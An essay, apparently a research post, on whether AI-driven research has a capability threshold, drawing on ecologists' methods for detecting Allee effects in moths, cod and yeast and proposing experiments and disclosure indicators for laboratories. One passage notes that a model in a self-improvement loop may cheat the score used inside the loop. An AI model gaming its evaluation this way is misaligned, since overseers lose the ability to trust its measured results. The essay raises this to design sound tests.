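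OpenAI's sevenfold figure is not necessarily much stronger evidence than METR's twofold, because OpenAI did not hold computing fixed, and a larger pretraining run also lowers the loss. The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI was catching up. By this account, the company had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of human research and a stock of unused computing all at once. In that case the steep fall would end once OpenAI had caught up. The commenter does not claim to have proved this, but the account explains the timing without assuming any help from AI.

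OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks the main effect of AI is still to come. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that he thinks a burst of new training algorithms could arrive as early as 2027, with AI helping to discover them.

The measurement may also be unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text. He adds that GPT-4o splits text into pieces differently from GPT-4, which can affect the loss. That change came almost two years before the break, so it is unlikely to have caused it.

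Capability and loss followed different curves. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. At 4.5 points per doubling, the 22-point difference corresponds to about thirty times as much training compute. In 2026 the loss broke its trend, but the Epoch index and MCI, another capability index, did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

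Anthropic released its own loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but warns that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Both companies' loss curves describe one part of capability, much as fertilisation rate describes one part of an animal's fitness.

### How far to extend the line

Forecasters disagree mainly about which row of the table to expect. The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), five days after METR published its assessment. All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only a 50 per cent chance that it would arrive before 2029. They now also give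 a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. This is good reason for anyone who had expected AI to contribute little so far to change their view substantially. Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. The estimate is weaker evidence that the pace will keep rising. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds.

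Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They think people and organisations will adapt more slowly, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects on society. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it is compatible with their view. If the most important research decisions are open-ended, progress on the index could double while AI's contribution to those decisions grew much less.

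There is less evidence on open-ended work, but it does not suggest that AI has stopped improving there. Besides the results in *TasteVal*, there is Anthropic's report that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged whether it had succeeded, so these figures are less reliable than scores on tests with known answers.

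### Is progress stalling now?

OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period of almost three years, and then fell steeply. Its models still improved greatly during the flat period through reinforcement learning, so only one part of development had stalled. Someone who saw only the loss graph might wrongly conclude that OpenAI had been stuck below a threshold and then crossed it.

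A laboratory that is growing now can still stall later. In the worked example with m = 0.7, a laboratory that starts below S = 4 grows at first, then levels off at 4. Its growth slows throughout, whereas Anthropic's has sped up. A laboratory approaching a stall should not speed up in this way unless extra computing is hiding a slowdown.

These records provide much less evidence about whether weaker AI would have stalled on its own. Human researchers did most of the work while AI was weak, and they may have helped it past a threshold, as immigrants can help a small population past one. Progress before 2025 shows only that people and weak AI could make progress together.

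Anthropic acknowledges that progress could stall if returns to larger models shrink, research judgement does not improve with scale, or chips and energy run short. It thinks a stall is unlikely and has not yet seen its measures level off. Any of these causes would keep already capable systems from improving, unlike a strong Allee effect, which would hold back less capable ones.

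## How do ecologists detect a threshold, and how often do they fail?

A laboratory's records cannot show whether weak AI would have stalled on its own. Ecologists have a similar problem, because the growth of a large population is a poor guide to how a small one would fare. They look for thresholds in three main ways. They compare growth with population size in past counts, start populations at different sizes to see which survive, or watch for slower recovery from shocks, which can mean that a population is close to collapse.

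All three often fail outside the laboratory. By 2009, ecologists had conclusive evidence of Allee effects in natural populations of 59 animal species, but for most populations they had no evidence of a critical density.

### Searching old counts

The cheapest method uses counts that somebody has already made. Gregory, Bradshaw and colleagues (2010), in *Limited evidence for the demographic Allee effect from numerous species across taxa*, collected population records for 1,198 species, from insects to mammals. They calculated growth per head from one year to the next and fitted five equations to each record. One assumed no growth on average, one assumed a constant rate, and one was the logistic model. The other two added a threshold to the constant-rate and logistic models. The logistic version was

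growth per head = r(1 − N/K)(N − A)/N

where A is the critical size. They then ranked the equations by how well they fitted, with a penalty for each extra parameter.

An equation with a threshold ranked first in only 13 of the 1,198 records, or 1.1 per cent. Gregory and colleagues cite two earlier searches that found it in 2.3 per cent of 128 fish stocks and 0.2 per cent of 3,269 records of various animals. When they added an equation for a weak Allee effect, an equation with some kind of Allee effect ranked first in 22 records instead of 13.

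Averaged over all the records, the threshold equations had 12 per cent of the statistical support. Gregory and colleagues take this to mean that positive density dependence might affect more than one natural population in ten. This is probably too generous. A threshold equation can always fit at least as well as its ordinary version, because setting A to zero makes the two identical. In a record of typical length, about 19 years, a threshold equation whose extra parameter is useless would still have about a fifth of the ordinary version's support after the penalty for that parameter. The threshold equations would therefore get about 11 per cent of the support over the whole collection even if no population had a threshold.

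But the low number of hits is also poor evidence that thresholds are rare, because the method missed known cases. The collection included records of the spongy moth and Atlantic cod. Other researchers had reported Allee effects in both species, but a threshold equation did not rank first for either.

Counting errors are one reason ecologists fail to detect Allee effects. Suppose a population holds steady at 100 animals, but observers count only 80 one year and 100 the next. The population seems to have grown by 25 per cent from a smaller size. Errors like this make small populations look as if they grow fast, which is the opposite of an Allee effect.

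Counting errors can also create false thresholds. When Gregory and colleagues added random errors to the counts, support shifted towards the threshold equations overall, but about half of the original 13 detections disappeared in a typical run. They had climate data for 11 of the 13 records, and in three of those an equation without a threshold had more support once they accounted for climate.

### Why so few counts come from small populations

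Populations move away from an unstable balance point, so few counts come from near it. In the worked example with a critical size of 20 and a carrying capacity of 100, growth per head rises with numbers only up to 60 animals. If one unit of time is a year, a population that starts at 25 passes 60 in less than two years. Of twenty annual counts, two would come from the range where added animals raise growth per head and eighteen from the range where crowding lowers it. A population that starts at 15 falls to a single animal in just over four years, so it also yields few counts.

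Animals in sparse populations are also hard to find. *Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth* gives this as the main reason ecologists have documented Allee effects so poorly.

A few low counts are not enough to reveal a threshold. In the 13 records where a threshold equation ranked first, the lowest count was typically 23.5 per cent of the highest, compared with 12.7 per cent in the others. Gregory and colleagues therefore found little support for the common view that missing low counts explain the shortage of Allee effects. But a population at an eighth of its peak may still be well above its critical size, and miscounting by a few animals matters most when the population is small.

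### A hundred thousand moth traps

The spongy moth is the main exception, because the US containment programme counts moths where they are scarce. Every year it sets out more than 100,000 traps, baited with the scent of females, along the edge of the moth's range. Johnson, Liebhold and colleagues (2006), in *Allee effects and pulsed invasion by the gypsy moth*, estimated a threshold of about 17 males per trap and an upper balance point of about 687.

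Ecologists also found an indirect sign of the threshold in the moth's range, which grew in bursts about four years apart between 1960 and 2002. Females cannot fly, but people accidentally carry eggs and caterpillars long distances. A colony founded this way fails if it starts below the threshold, so the range stops growing until populations at its edge are large enough to send out more founders. Simulations with a threshold and occasional long journeys produced bursts four years apart. Removing either the threshold or the long journeys made the bursts disappear.

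Growth rates are unreliable at low densities, which makes the threshold hard to estimate. If a trap catches one moth this year and three next year, the population seems to have tripled, but the two extra moths may have been caught by chance. Tobin, Whitmire and colleagues (2007), in *Invasion speed is affected by geographical variation*, therefore ignored the size of each change. They divided the map into squares five kilometres wide and compared each square's density in consecutive years, which gave about 65,000 pairs. For each starting density, they calculated the share of squares that held steady or grew. The threshold is the lowest density at which that share reaches half. The method worked on simulated moths with a known threshold of 30.

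Walter, Grayson and colleagues (2020), in *Spatiotemporal Variability in Allee Effects of Invading Gypsy Moth Populations*, repeated the analysis with about twenty years of data and smaller regions.

| Area | Threshold in 2007 (moths per trap) | Thresholds in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin (with Minnesota in 2020) | 2.2 | 0, 1.4, 0 and 2.3 |
| Illinois, Indiana and Ohio | Decline at all densities | 11.7 and 6.8; decline at all densities in two regions |
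| West Virginia, Virginia and North Carolina | 20.7 | 5.2 and 2.4; decline at all densities in one region |

The figure of 20.7 came from combining mountain forests, where the threshold was low, with a hot coastal plain, where the moths tended to decline at any density, so it did not describe any particular place. The threshold also varied more from year to year than from place to place. Every region had years with no threshold, and nine of the eleven regions had years in which populations of every size tended to shrink.

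The Allee effect is still real, even though the species has no single critical density. In all three areas of the 2007 study, the moth spread more slowly in years when sparse colonies did worse, with correlations between −0.74 and −0.95.

### One stock of cod

Fisheries scientists rarely have thousands of populations to compare. Perälä, Hutchings and Kuparinen (2022), in *Allee effects and the Allee-effect zone in northwest Atlantic cod*, studied one stock off the south coast of Newfoundland from 1959 to 2017. They asked how many young fish, or recruits, each year's spawning adults produced. One of their equations was

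recruits = Rmax / (1 + (B50/B)^c)

Here B is the weight of the spawning adults, Rmax is the largest possible number of recruits, and B50 is the weight that produces half that number. The exponent c determines how the number of recruits per tonne of adults changes as a small stock shrinks. If c is 1, each tonne produces the most recruits when there are fewest adults. If c is 2, halving an already small stock also halves the recruits per tonne, so the total number of recruits falls to a quarter.

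The data strongly favoured values above 1. The estimated threshold was 86,200 tonnes with this equation and 90,400 tonnes with another, a little under half of the largest stock on record.

This threshold is the point where the curve of recruits against adults changes from bending upwards to bending downwards. A stock below it reproduces less well per adult as it gets smaller, but whether the stock shrinks also depends on how many adults die. So despite its name, the threshold is not a critical size like the one in the worked example. The result is good evidence of positive density dependence, but it doesn't show whether the Allee effect is weak or strong.

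The estimated threshold also depended on the assumptions. When Perälä and colleagues halved the largest values they allowed for Rmax and B50, the two estimates fell to 61,600 and 65,400 tonnes, below the original 95 per cent intervals, which started at 67,100 and 70,300 tonnes. The evidence that c was above 1 did not change.

Ecologists who look only at recruits can also miss an Allee effect. In another Canadian stock, in the southern Gulf of St Lawrence, recruits per adult did not fall as the stock shrank, but the death rate from causes other than fishing rose. *Increased natural mortality at low abundance can generate an Allee effect* reports that this death rate had more than tripled in two decades, possibly because predators took a larger share of a smaller stock.

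### Starting from different sizes

In a laboratory, researchers can choose each population's starting density. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, used baker's yeast, which digests table sugar outside its cells, so each cell also feeds on sugar that its neighbours have broken down. The yeast grew about 40 per cent faster per cell at medium densities than at low ones.

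Every day the researchers moved a small sample of each culture to fresh sugar solution and threw the rest away. Discarding cells this way acted as a death rate that they could set exactly. A culture diluted 750-fold has to double about nine and a half times a day to maintain its population, and one diluted 1,400-fold has to double about ten and a half times.

Dai and colleagues started cultures at many densities and followed them for six days. Cultures that began below a critical density died out, while those that began above it rose to a stable density. Near the critical density, some identical cultures survived and others did not. The team repeated the experiment at eight dilutions. As dilution increased, the critical density rose and the stable density fell until the two met, as they do in the hunted population in the worked example. At a dilution of 250, every culture survived. Between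 500 and 1,600, survival depended on the starting density, and at higher dilutions every culture collapsed.

This is about as direct as evidence for a threshold and a fold can be. But an experimenter could easily have missed both, since the same yeast had no threshold at the gentlest dilution.

### Slow recovery as a warning

Fishery managers want to avoid experiments like this because the experiments destroy populations. A population near a fold recovers more slowly from small shocks, which should give managers some warning. Mathematicians call this slower recovery critical slowing down.

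In the worked example, hunting at rate m lowers the stable population N* towards the fold at 60 animals. A small displacement x from the stable population shrinks at a rate proportional to its size:

dx/dt = −qx, with q = 0.001N*(N* − 60)

As N* approaches 60, q approaches zero, because the growth curve is flat at its peak and a displaced population returns only slowly. A displacement fades as e^(−qt), so when q is small each count resembles the previous one. New shocks also arrive before the effects of old ones have faded, so the effects accumulate. If random shocks add variance s per unit of time, the variance of the population settles at s/(2q).

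| Hunting rate m | Stable population | Time for half a shock to fade | Correlation between counts one unit apart | Variance, compared with no hunting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 84 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 1.9 |
| 0.7 | 74 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 3.8 |
| 0.79 | 64 | 2.4 | 0.75 | 14 |

The population has lost only about a third of its animals by the last row, but its variance is fourteen times as high.

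Dai and colleagues looked for the same signs in their yeast. At each dilution they tracked at least 46 cultures for five days after the cultures reached their stable density. As the dilution approached the fold, the relative size of the fluctuations more than quadrupled. The time over which one day's density stayed correlated with later densities grew from less than two days to more than a week. A third proposed signal, a lopsided distribution of densities, did not appear. In a separate test, cultures at low dilutions recovered from a day of heavy salt, but those at high dilutions died out.

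Two years earlier, John Drake and Blaine Griffen had looked for warnings in laboratory populations of water fleas. They cut the food supply of some and kept it constant for others. They report that four statistical indicators gave signs of the approaching transition as early as 110 days before it, or about eight generations (Drake and Griffen, 2010). Without the constant-food populations for comparison, changes left over from the start of the experiment were hard to tell apart from a warning.

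However, the water fleas probably had no threshold. Dai and colleagues point out that the fleas' extinction was not catastrophic. Once food ran too low, the population size it could support had reached zero. The same happens to an ordinary logistic population under hunting. If the population grows at rate r when small and hunting kills its members at a per-capita rate m, its equilibrium size and its rate of return to equilibrium, r − m, both fall to zero as m approaches r. Slow recovery therefore shows that a population is close to some change, but not that a critical size exists.

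### False alarms and missed collapses

Researchers usually cannot wait for a lake or a fish stock to collapse, so they study ones that already have. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) showed how this choice can mislead them. Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems with two stable states that were not approaching a fold, and some collapsed by chance. Common warning statistics gave more false positives when applied only to the systems that had collapsed. In an early run described in *prosecutor's fallacy initial look* (Boettiger, 2012), 129 of 1,000 systems collapsed by chance.

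A population can crash by chance only if a run of bad luck carries it down to the threshold. As it nears the threshold, little pushes it back toward its usual size, so its last few counts vary widely, but each is close to the one before. This pattern looks like critical slowing down, even though neither the species nor its surroundings have changed.

Prosecutors make a similar mistake when they argue that a defendant is probably guilty because the evidence would be unlikely if he were innocent. Suppose, for example, that 20 of 1,000 fish stocks are approaching a fold, and that variance rises in 80 per cent of them but also in 20 per cent of the others. Rising variance will look like a reliable warning to someone who studies only the 20, but a manager who watches all 1,000 will get 212 alarms, of which only 16 are correct.

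Ecologists can also miss a coming collapse. Peretti and Munch found that levels of noise common in real data can prevent detection where it ought to work (cited in Boettiger, *prosecutors fallacy*, 2012). *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) adds that variance sometimes fails to rise before a fold, and that some kinds of sudden change may give no warning. In later experiments with yeast, both variation and correlation rose before collapse, whether the researchers slowly raised the death rate or slowly cut the nutrients, but how well each signal worked depended on which they changed.

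The signals also do not give a reliable date. In 2024 Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues examined attempts to predict when the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north, will collapse. The same method gave dates from 2050 to 8065, depending on the data and assumptions.

Boettiger and Hastings prefer to fit two complete models to the data, one in which conditions worsen and one in which they stay constant, and compare them. In their simulations this method was less prone to the bias, but it works only if one of the models is roughly right. Replicated experiments avoid the bias altogether.

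### How much data does a test need?

The first requirement is data from small populations, because even precise measurements at high numbers don't show what happens at low ones. In the worked example, growth per head is 0.6 at 80 animals and zero at 100. A straight line through those two points predicts a rate of 3 in a nearly empty habitat, where the true rate is −1. For cod, Perälä and colleagues refitted their equations after adding each year's data. In 1965 the evidence for an Allee effect was still weak. By 1977, when the record included years with few spawning adults, it was very strong, and the next forty years of data hardly changed it.

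The length of the record matters most for the warning signals. The correlation between counts is 0.13 in the second row of the table above and 0.35 in the third. For even a 50 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference between them, a manager would need about 140 counts at each hunting rate, or more than a century of annual surveys. The yeast experiment collected at least 230 measurements at each dilution in five days by running the cultures side by side.

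Repeating an experiment also lets ecologists tell a threshold from bad luck. In the noisy version of the worked example, the chance of success rose by about 12 percentage points between 10 and 15 founders and by about 24 between 15 and 20. Without an Allee effect, the second increase would be smaller than the first, so an experimenter has to show that it is larger. If the experimenter recorded only which populations survived, an even chance of detecting this would take about 200 populations at each size. Measuring growth every day, as Dai and colleagues did, gives far more information about each population.

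A cod stock, like the AI industry, has only one history, and a longer record does not fully make up for that because conditions change as the counts accumulate. Walter and colleagues found that spongy moth thresholds tended to differ somewhat between successive years, so a threshold estimated from twenty years of data may not be right for a particular year. They could detect this only because they had thousands of squares to compare within each year.

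## What observations would reveal a threshold in AI development?

The AI industry has only one history, but developers can copy a model exactly and restart it as often as they can afford. They can therefore test for a threshold by experiment, as long as competing hypotheses predict different results.

There are four main hypotheses. Progress may be smooth, with no threshold. There may be a feedback threshold, past which growth starts to speed up, or a level threshold, below which progress stalls. Or AI may cause a temporary burst of progress that ends at a ceiling, for example when AI has made every improvement available in the part of the work it can do.

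| Hypothesis | Growth as capability rises, with people and chips fixed | Matched runs from weak and strong models | AI tools taken away | Temporary boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth growth | Positive, but slowing | All improve; weak ones improve proportionally faster | Research slows; software stays as good as it was | Percentage lead shrinks |
| Feedback threshold | Positive; slows, then speeds up | All improve; above the threshold, strong ones pull ahead | Research slows, and by more as AI does more of the work | Percentage lead shrinks below the threshold and grows above it |
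| Level threshold | Negative over some range, positive above it | Weak ones fall back; strong ones climb | Software itself may get worse | Fades if it ends too early; lasts if it carries software across |
| Burst to a ceiling | Speeds up, then falls to zero | All end at about the same level | Research slows, but this matters little near the ceiling | Ceiling arrives sooner; the lead then vanishes |

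The last column follows from the growth equation. With people and chips fixed, a laboratory that gets a temporary boost follows the same path as before, only earlier. Suppose a boost puts a laboratory 0.1 units of time ahead in the worked example without losses. Its software is then better than it would have been without the boost by about 11 per cent at S = 1, 6 per cent at S = 10 and 11 per cent at S = 100. The head start in time stays the same, so the lead in software quality rises and falls with the growth rate. At a ceiling, where growth is zero, the head start gives no lead.

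More than one hypothesis can be true. A laboratory could cross a feedback threshold, speed up for several years and then reach a ceiling.

### Why a steep curve settles little

Growing inputs alone can double the rate of progress. Suppose AI gives no help with research, the software level is proportional to all the research effort so far, and research effort and training compute both double every year. The software level then doubles every year too. If each doubling adds 4.5 index points, software and training compute each add 4.5 points a year, or 9 in total.

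The laboratory then raises more money, and both inputs start to grow fourfold a year. Its models gain about 15 points in the first year, 17 in the second and almost 18 in the third. The pace has doubled and has risen for three years in a row. On a graph this would look like a takeoff, although AI has done none of the research.

Burtsev concludes that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification, because feedback just strong enough to amplify itself can look like ordinary progress. He thinks a better sign is that each gain in AI's research ability becomes more effective at producing the next. Measuring this requires experiments that hold people and computing power fixed, or at least good records of both.

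### What is each capability point worth?

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that growth accelerates if each point on the Epoch index makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the current figure is about 9 per cent. That estimate relies on a staff survey, so they ask laboratories to run a randomised trial of how much extra capability adds to research productivity.

A laboratory could choose a set of current research problems and randomly assign teams to use an older or a newer model, giving every team the same working hours and computing power for experiments. It would then divide the difference in the two groups' progress by the difference in the models' capability scores. The laboratory would repeat the trial with each new model. If the progress gained per point of capability rose from one trial to the next, that would show that the feedback was getting stronger.

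Such trials need many more teams when the models are close together. Suppose similar teams' results typically differ by about half. If the models were one point apart, the laboratory would need about 1,100 teams per model to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a gain of 9 per cent per point from one of 15 per cent. If they were ten points apart, 11 teams per model would be enough, but an average over ten points could hide a recent rise.

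Cunningham and colleagues also derive a rough check from a laboratory's accounts. If the laboratory spends its money efficiently, then

gain per point = γ × share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers

where γ measures how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Existing estimates put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach 15 per cent per point, a laboratory would therefore have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI, and at the lower value of γ, all of it. The estimates of γ are several years old and combine two studies with different tasks, so this is only a rough guide.

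Laboratories don't publish the share of research computing that runs their coding models. OpenAI reported that its share grew a hundredfold, but this is hard to interpret without a starting figure, because the share could have risen from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent.

### Taking AI away at random

Without losses, growth speeds up once AI supplies a share 1/r of the research labour. A laboratory could estimate AI's share by randomly assigning some teams to work without AI for a few weeks. Suppose teams with AI do M times as much research as teams without it. If AI labour adds to human labour and nobody duplicates work, AI's share is 1 − 1/M, so growth speeds up once M exceeds r/(r − 1).

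| Returns to research r | AI share needed | Productivity ratio M needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 93% | about 15 |
| 1.26 | 79% | 4.8 |
| 1.89 | 53% | 2.1 |
| 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 4 | 25% | 1.3 |

If the fourfold gain that Anthropic staff reported were accurate and applied to all their research, AI would supply 75 per cent of the labour. That would be enough to cross the threshold if r is 1.89, but not if it is 1.26, so even a perfect trial would not settle the question without a better estimate of r.

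The largest uncertainty is how fast AI is becoming more efficient. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning this rate exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an intelligence explosion occurs, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24 per cent. When the simulations are ranked by efficiency growth, an explosion occurred in none of the slowest fifth and in 85 per cent of the fastest fifth.

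*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes a fuller trial that compares people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. It warns that the results depend on the tasks and on people's skill. Briefly withdrawing AI could also exaggerate its contribution if researchers are out of practice at work they used to do themselves.

In a related figure published by Anthropic, Chan, Winter and colleagues report that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. This is rapid automation, but the figure doesn't measure AI's share of research labour. It leaves out AI's contribution to work that people supervise closely, and AI may do far more on the tasks it handles alone than people would have done.

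### The same loop from a ladder of models

Most comparisons of self-improvement loops have used models that differ in more than ability. A better experiment would use saved copies of one model from different stages of its training. Researchers would run the same loop several times from each copy, with the same budget, and score the results on test questions not used in the loop.

The table shows what they would find after two units of time in the worked example, with and without losses.

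| Starting level S | After two units, no losses | After two units, m = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39 | 9 |
| 20 | 105 | 19 |
| 30 | 226 | 32 |
| 40 | 454 | 51 |

Without losses, the stronger systems pull ahead but all of them improve, so a widening gap alone does not show a level threshold. With losses, systems that start below 25 get worse and the others improve. The fall from 20 to 19 is small, though, and a short experiment with noisy scores could easily miss it.

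Repeated runs from a model near the suspected threshold would make the pattern clearer. Chance would send some runs up and others down, so the final scores would form two groups. If the groups are the same size and follow bell curves of equal width, the combined scores have two peaks only when the group averages are more than two within-group standard deviations apart. The runs must be long enough for the groups to separate. In some runs, the model may also find a way to cheat the score used inside the loop, which is why the outside test matters.

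The researchers should run the full series of models twice, once replacing each version with the next and once keeping whichever version is better. If weak models decline only when the loop discards the old version, the threshold comes from that rule and is weak evidence about a laboratory, which keeps its old models. A third set of runs could add a fixed amount of human-written data each round, to test whether outside help removes the stall.

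### When do people become better value?

In July, METR (2026) introduced the expenditure horizon, a measure that compares AI agents with human researchers on an optimisation problem. It is the budget at which an agent and the researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only up to that budget, because agents tend to run out of useful ideas sooner than people.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two leading contestants and had an AI model estimate the work behind each record. It concluded that each 1 per cent gain in speed had recently taken about 16 hours of labour, or $2,500.

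METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a record from March 2026. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR measured them again. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 per cent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent faster. The four models that made real gains had horizons between $600 and $3,300, while the whole contest had used about $250,000 of human labour.

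The older models found no improvement to the program, but they didn't make it worse either. Their failure shows only that the newer models are better at finding an improvement, not that there is a level threshold.

These horizons are rough. Opus 4.8's horizon would fall from $3,300 to $120 if people needed only $1,000 for a 1 per cent gain, and rise to $14,400 if they needed $10,000. The horizons are also out of date. As The Decoder points out, METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and developers have released stronger models since.

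The shape of the spending curve may be more useful than the horizon itself. The agents tended to make quick gains and then level off, although the newer ones kept finding improvements after spending thousands of dollars. METR compares an agent to someone who can pick apples only up to a certain height. If each new model can find improvements that earlier models couldn't reach, AI progress could continue as a series of bursts.

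An agent that is better value than people at every budget has no expenditure horizon. METR thinks that if this were true across all of frontier AI research, the research would count as automated by many definitions. Researchers could then measure the cost of the improvements that agents make. If the cost of each 1 per cent gain fell, that would be a sign of acceleration, unless it fell only because computing became cheaper.

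The speedrun also gives some evidence about r. The labour needed for a 1 per cent gain stayed roughly the same while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the growth equation, this would mean ideas were not getting harder to find, so r would be very large and AI would need to do only a small share of the labour for growth to speed up. METR doubts this would hold over a wider range, and its estimates of the hours worked are very uncertain.

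### Slow recovery

Slow recovery can warn that a fish stock is near collapse because the stock has a stable size to return to, but a growing laboratory has no such level. In the worked example without losses, a laboratory that loses 10 per cent of its software level at S = 4 falls about 0.15 units of time behind its old path and stays that far behind, however healthy it is.

The percentage shortfall shrinks while growth is slowing and stops shrinking at S = 10, where growth starts to speed up. Slowing recovery would therefore point to a feedback threshold, not to a level below which progress stalls. But the recovery could be too slow to observe. In the scenario from Burtsev's model where R starts at 0.75, a small shortfall would take about 34 years to halve at its initial rate, but the system crosses its feedback threshold after about three years.

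The method makes more sense for a system on a plateau. With m = 0.7, a laboratory stuck at S = 4 recovers from half of a small shock in 4.6 units of time. This rises to 6.2 units with 10 per cent more researchers and 13.9 with 20 per cent more. Slow recovery would be a sign that the stall was about to end, since 22.5 per cent more researchers would remove it. The easiest place to test this is a self-training loop that has levelled off. An experimenter could slightly damage many copies of the model and time their recovery.

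### Does software get worse?

A level threshold requires software to lose much of its level when research stops. In the worked example, it would have to lose almost half its level per unit of time. A laboratory could test for such losses by having staff who know last year's training method only from the records run it on this year's chips, then comparing the capability per unit of computing with last year's result. If the method still works about as well, a level threshold is very unlikely.

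METR did something similar on a small scale when it reran the record-setting speedrun program before testing its agents. The program ran slightly slower than it had originally, which METR attributes to noise and hardware differences.

Two other results would count against a level threshold. One is that weak models in a ladder experiment improve slowly but never decline. The other is that a laboratory gives up its AI tools and slows down, but its software doesn't get worse.

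A feedback threshold is harder to rule out. If growth slows when people and chips stop increasing, AI has not yet crossed the threshold, but it might later. The best evidence against such a threshold would be consistent estimates of r below 1, because growth never speeds up at those values.

### What laboratories publish, and what they withhold

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 indicators of how far AI has automated AI research. Many concern human oversight, but several would help test for a threshold, including staff numbers, how researchers spend their time, how computing is used, and the share of research spending that goes on computing. Cunningham and colleagues ask for similar data. The table shows the main gaps.

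| What outsiders need to know | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the software level | Outside estimates, mostly from threefold to tenfold a year | Training computing of most models since 2024 |
| Human labour | Estimates of total staff | Researchers counted separately, by seniority |
| Computing for experiments | Outside estimates for a few developers | Amounts by year and research area |
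| Computing that runs AI researchers | Growth in one share at OpenAI | The share itself |
| Work that AI has automated | Anthropic's overall shares, from 378 kinds of task | The list of tasks and the rating of each |
| Gain from more capable models | Staff surveys | Randomised trials |

We also lack a figure for how well computing can replace people. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and computing, which would be expensive. It would be cheaper to vary AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If they expected doubling both to double progress, but doubling either alone to add hardly any, that would suggest research needs people and computing in nearly fixed proportions.

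Laboratories have reasons to withhold some of this. Chan, Padarath and colleagues rate computing use as fairly easy to report but highly sensitive, because it reveals a company's resources and research productivity to competitors. They suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps with only industry-wide totals published. Chan, Winter and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either do not properly cover AI research inside companies or do not specify which figures to report. In a note on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, METR welcomes the data that laboratories had released over the previous six months but says they could release much more.

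Even complete figures could be misread. Spending on computing can rise because of larger training runs rather than automation. Staff numbers may grow until research is almost fully automated, because AI makes the remaining human work more valuable. Rapid efficiency growth does not rule out a ceiling, because efficiency can improve while the best achievable score stays the same.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues also warn that many of their indicators show automation only after it has happened. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed values of its published metrics that would trigger limits.

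An indicator that tracks the share of research done by AI may barely change during the last steps of automation. If AI does 99 per cent of research almost instantly, the work left to people still limits research to 100 times its speed without AI. If AI's share rises to 99.5 per cent, the limit doubles to 200 times, but the indicator rises by only half a percentage point.
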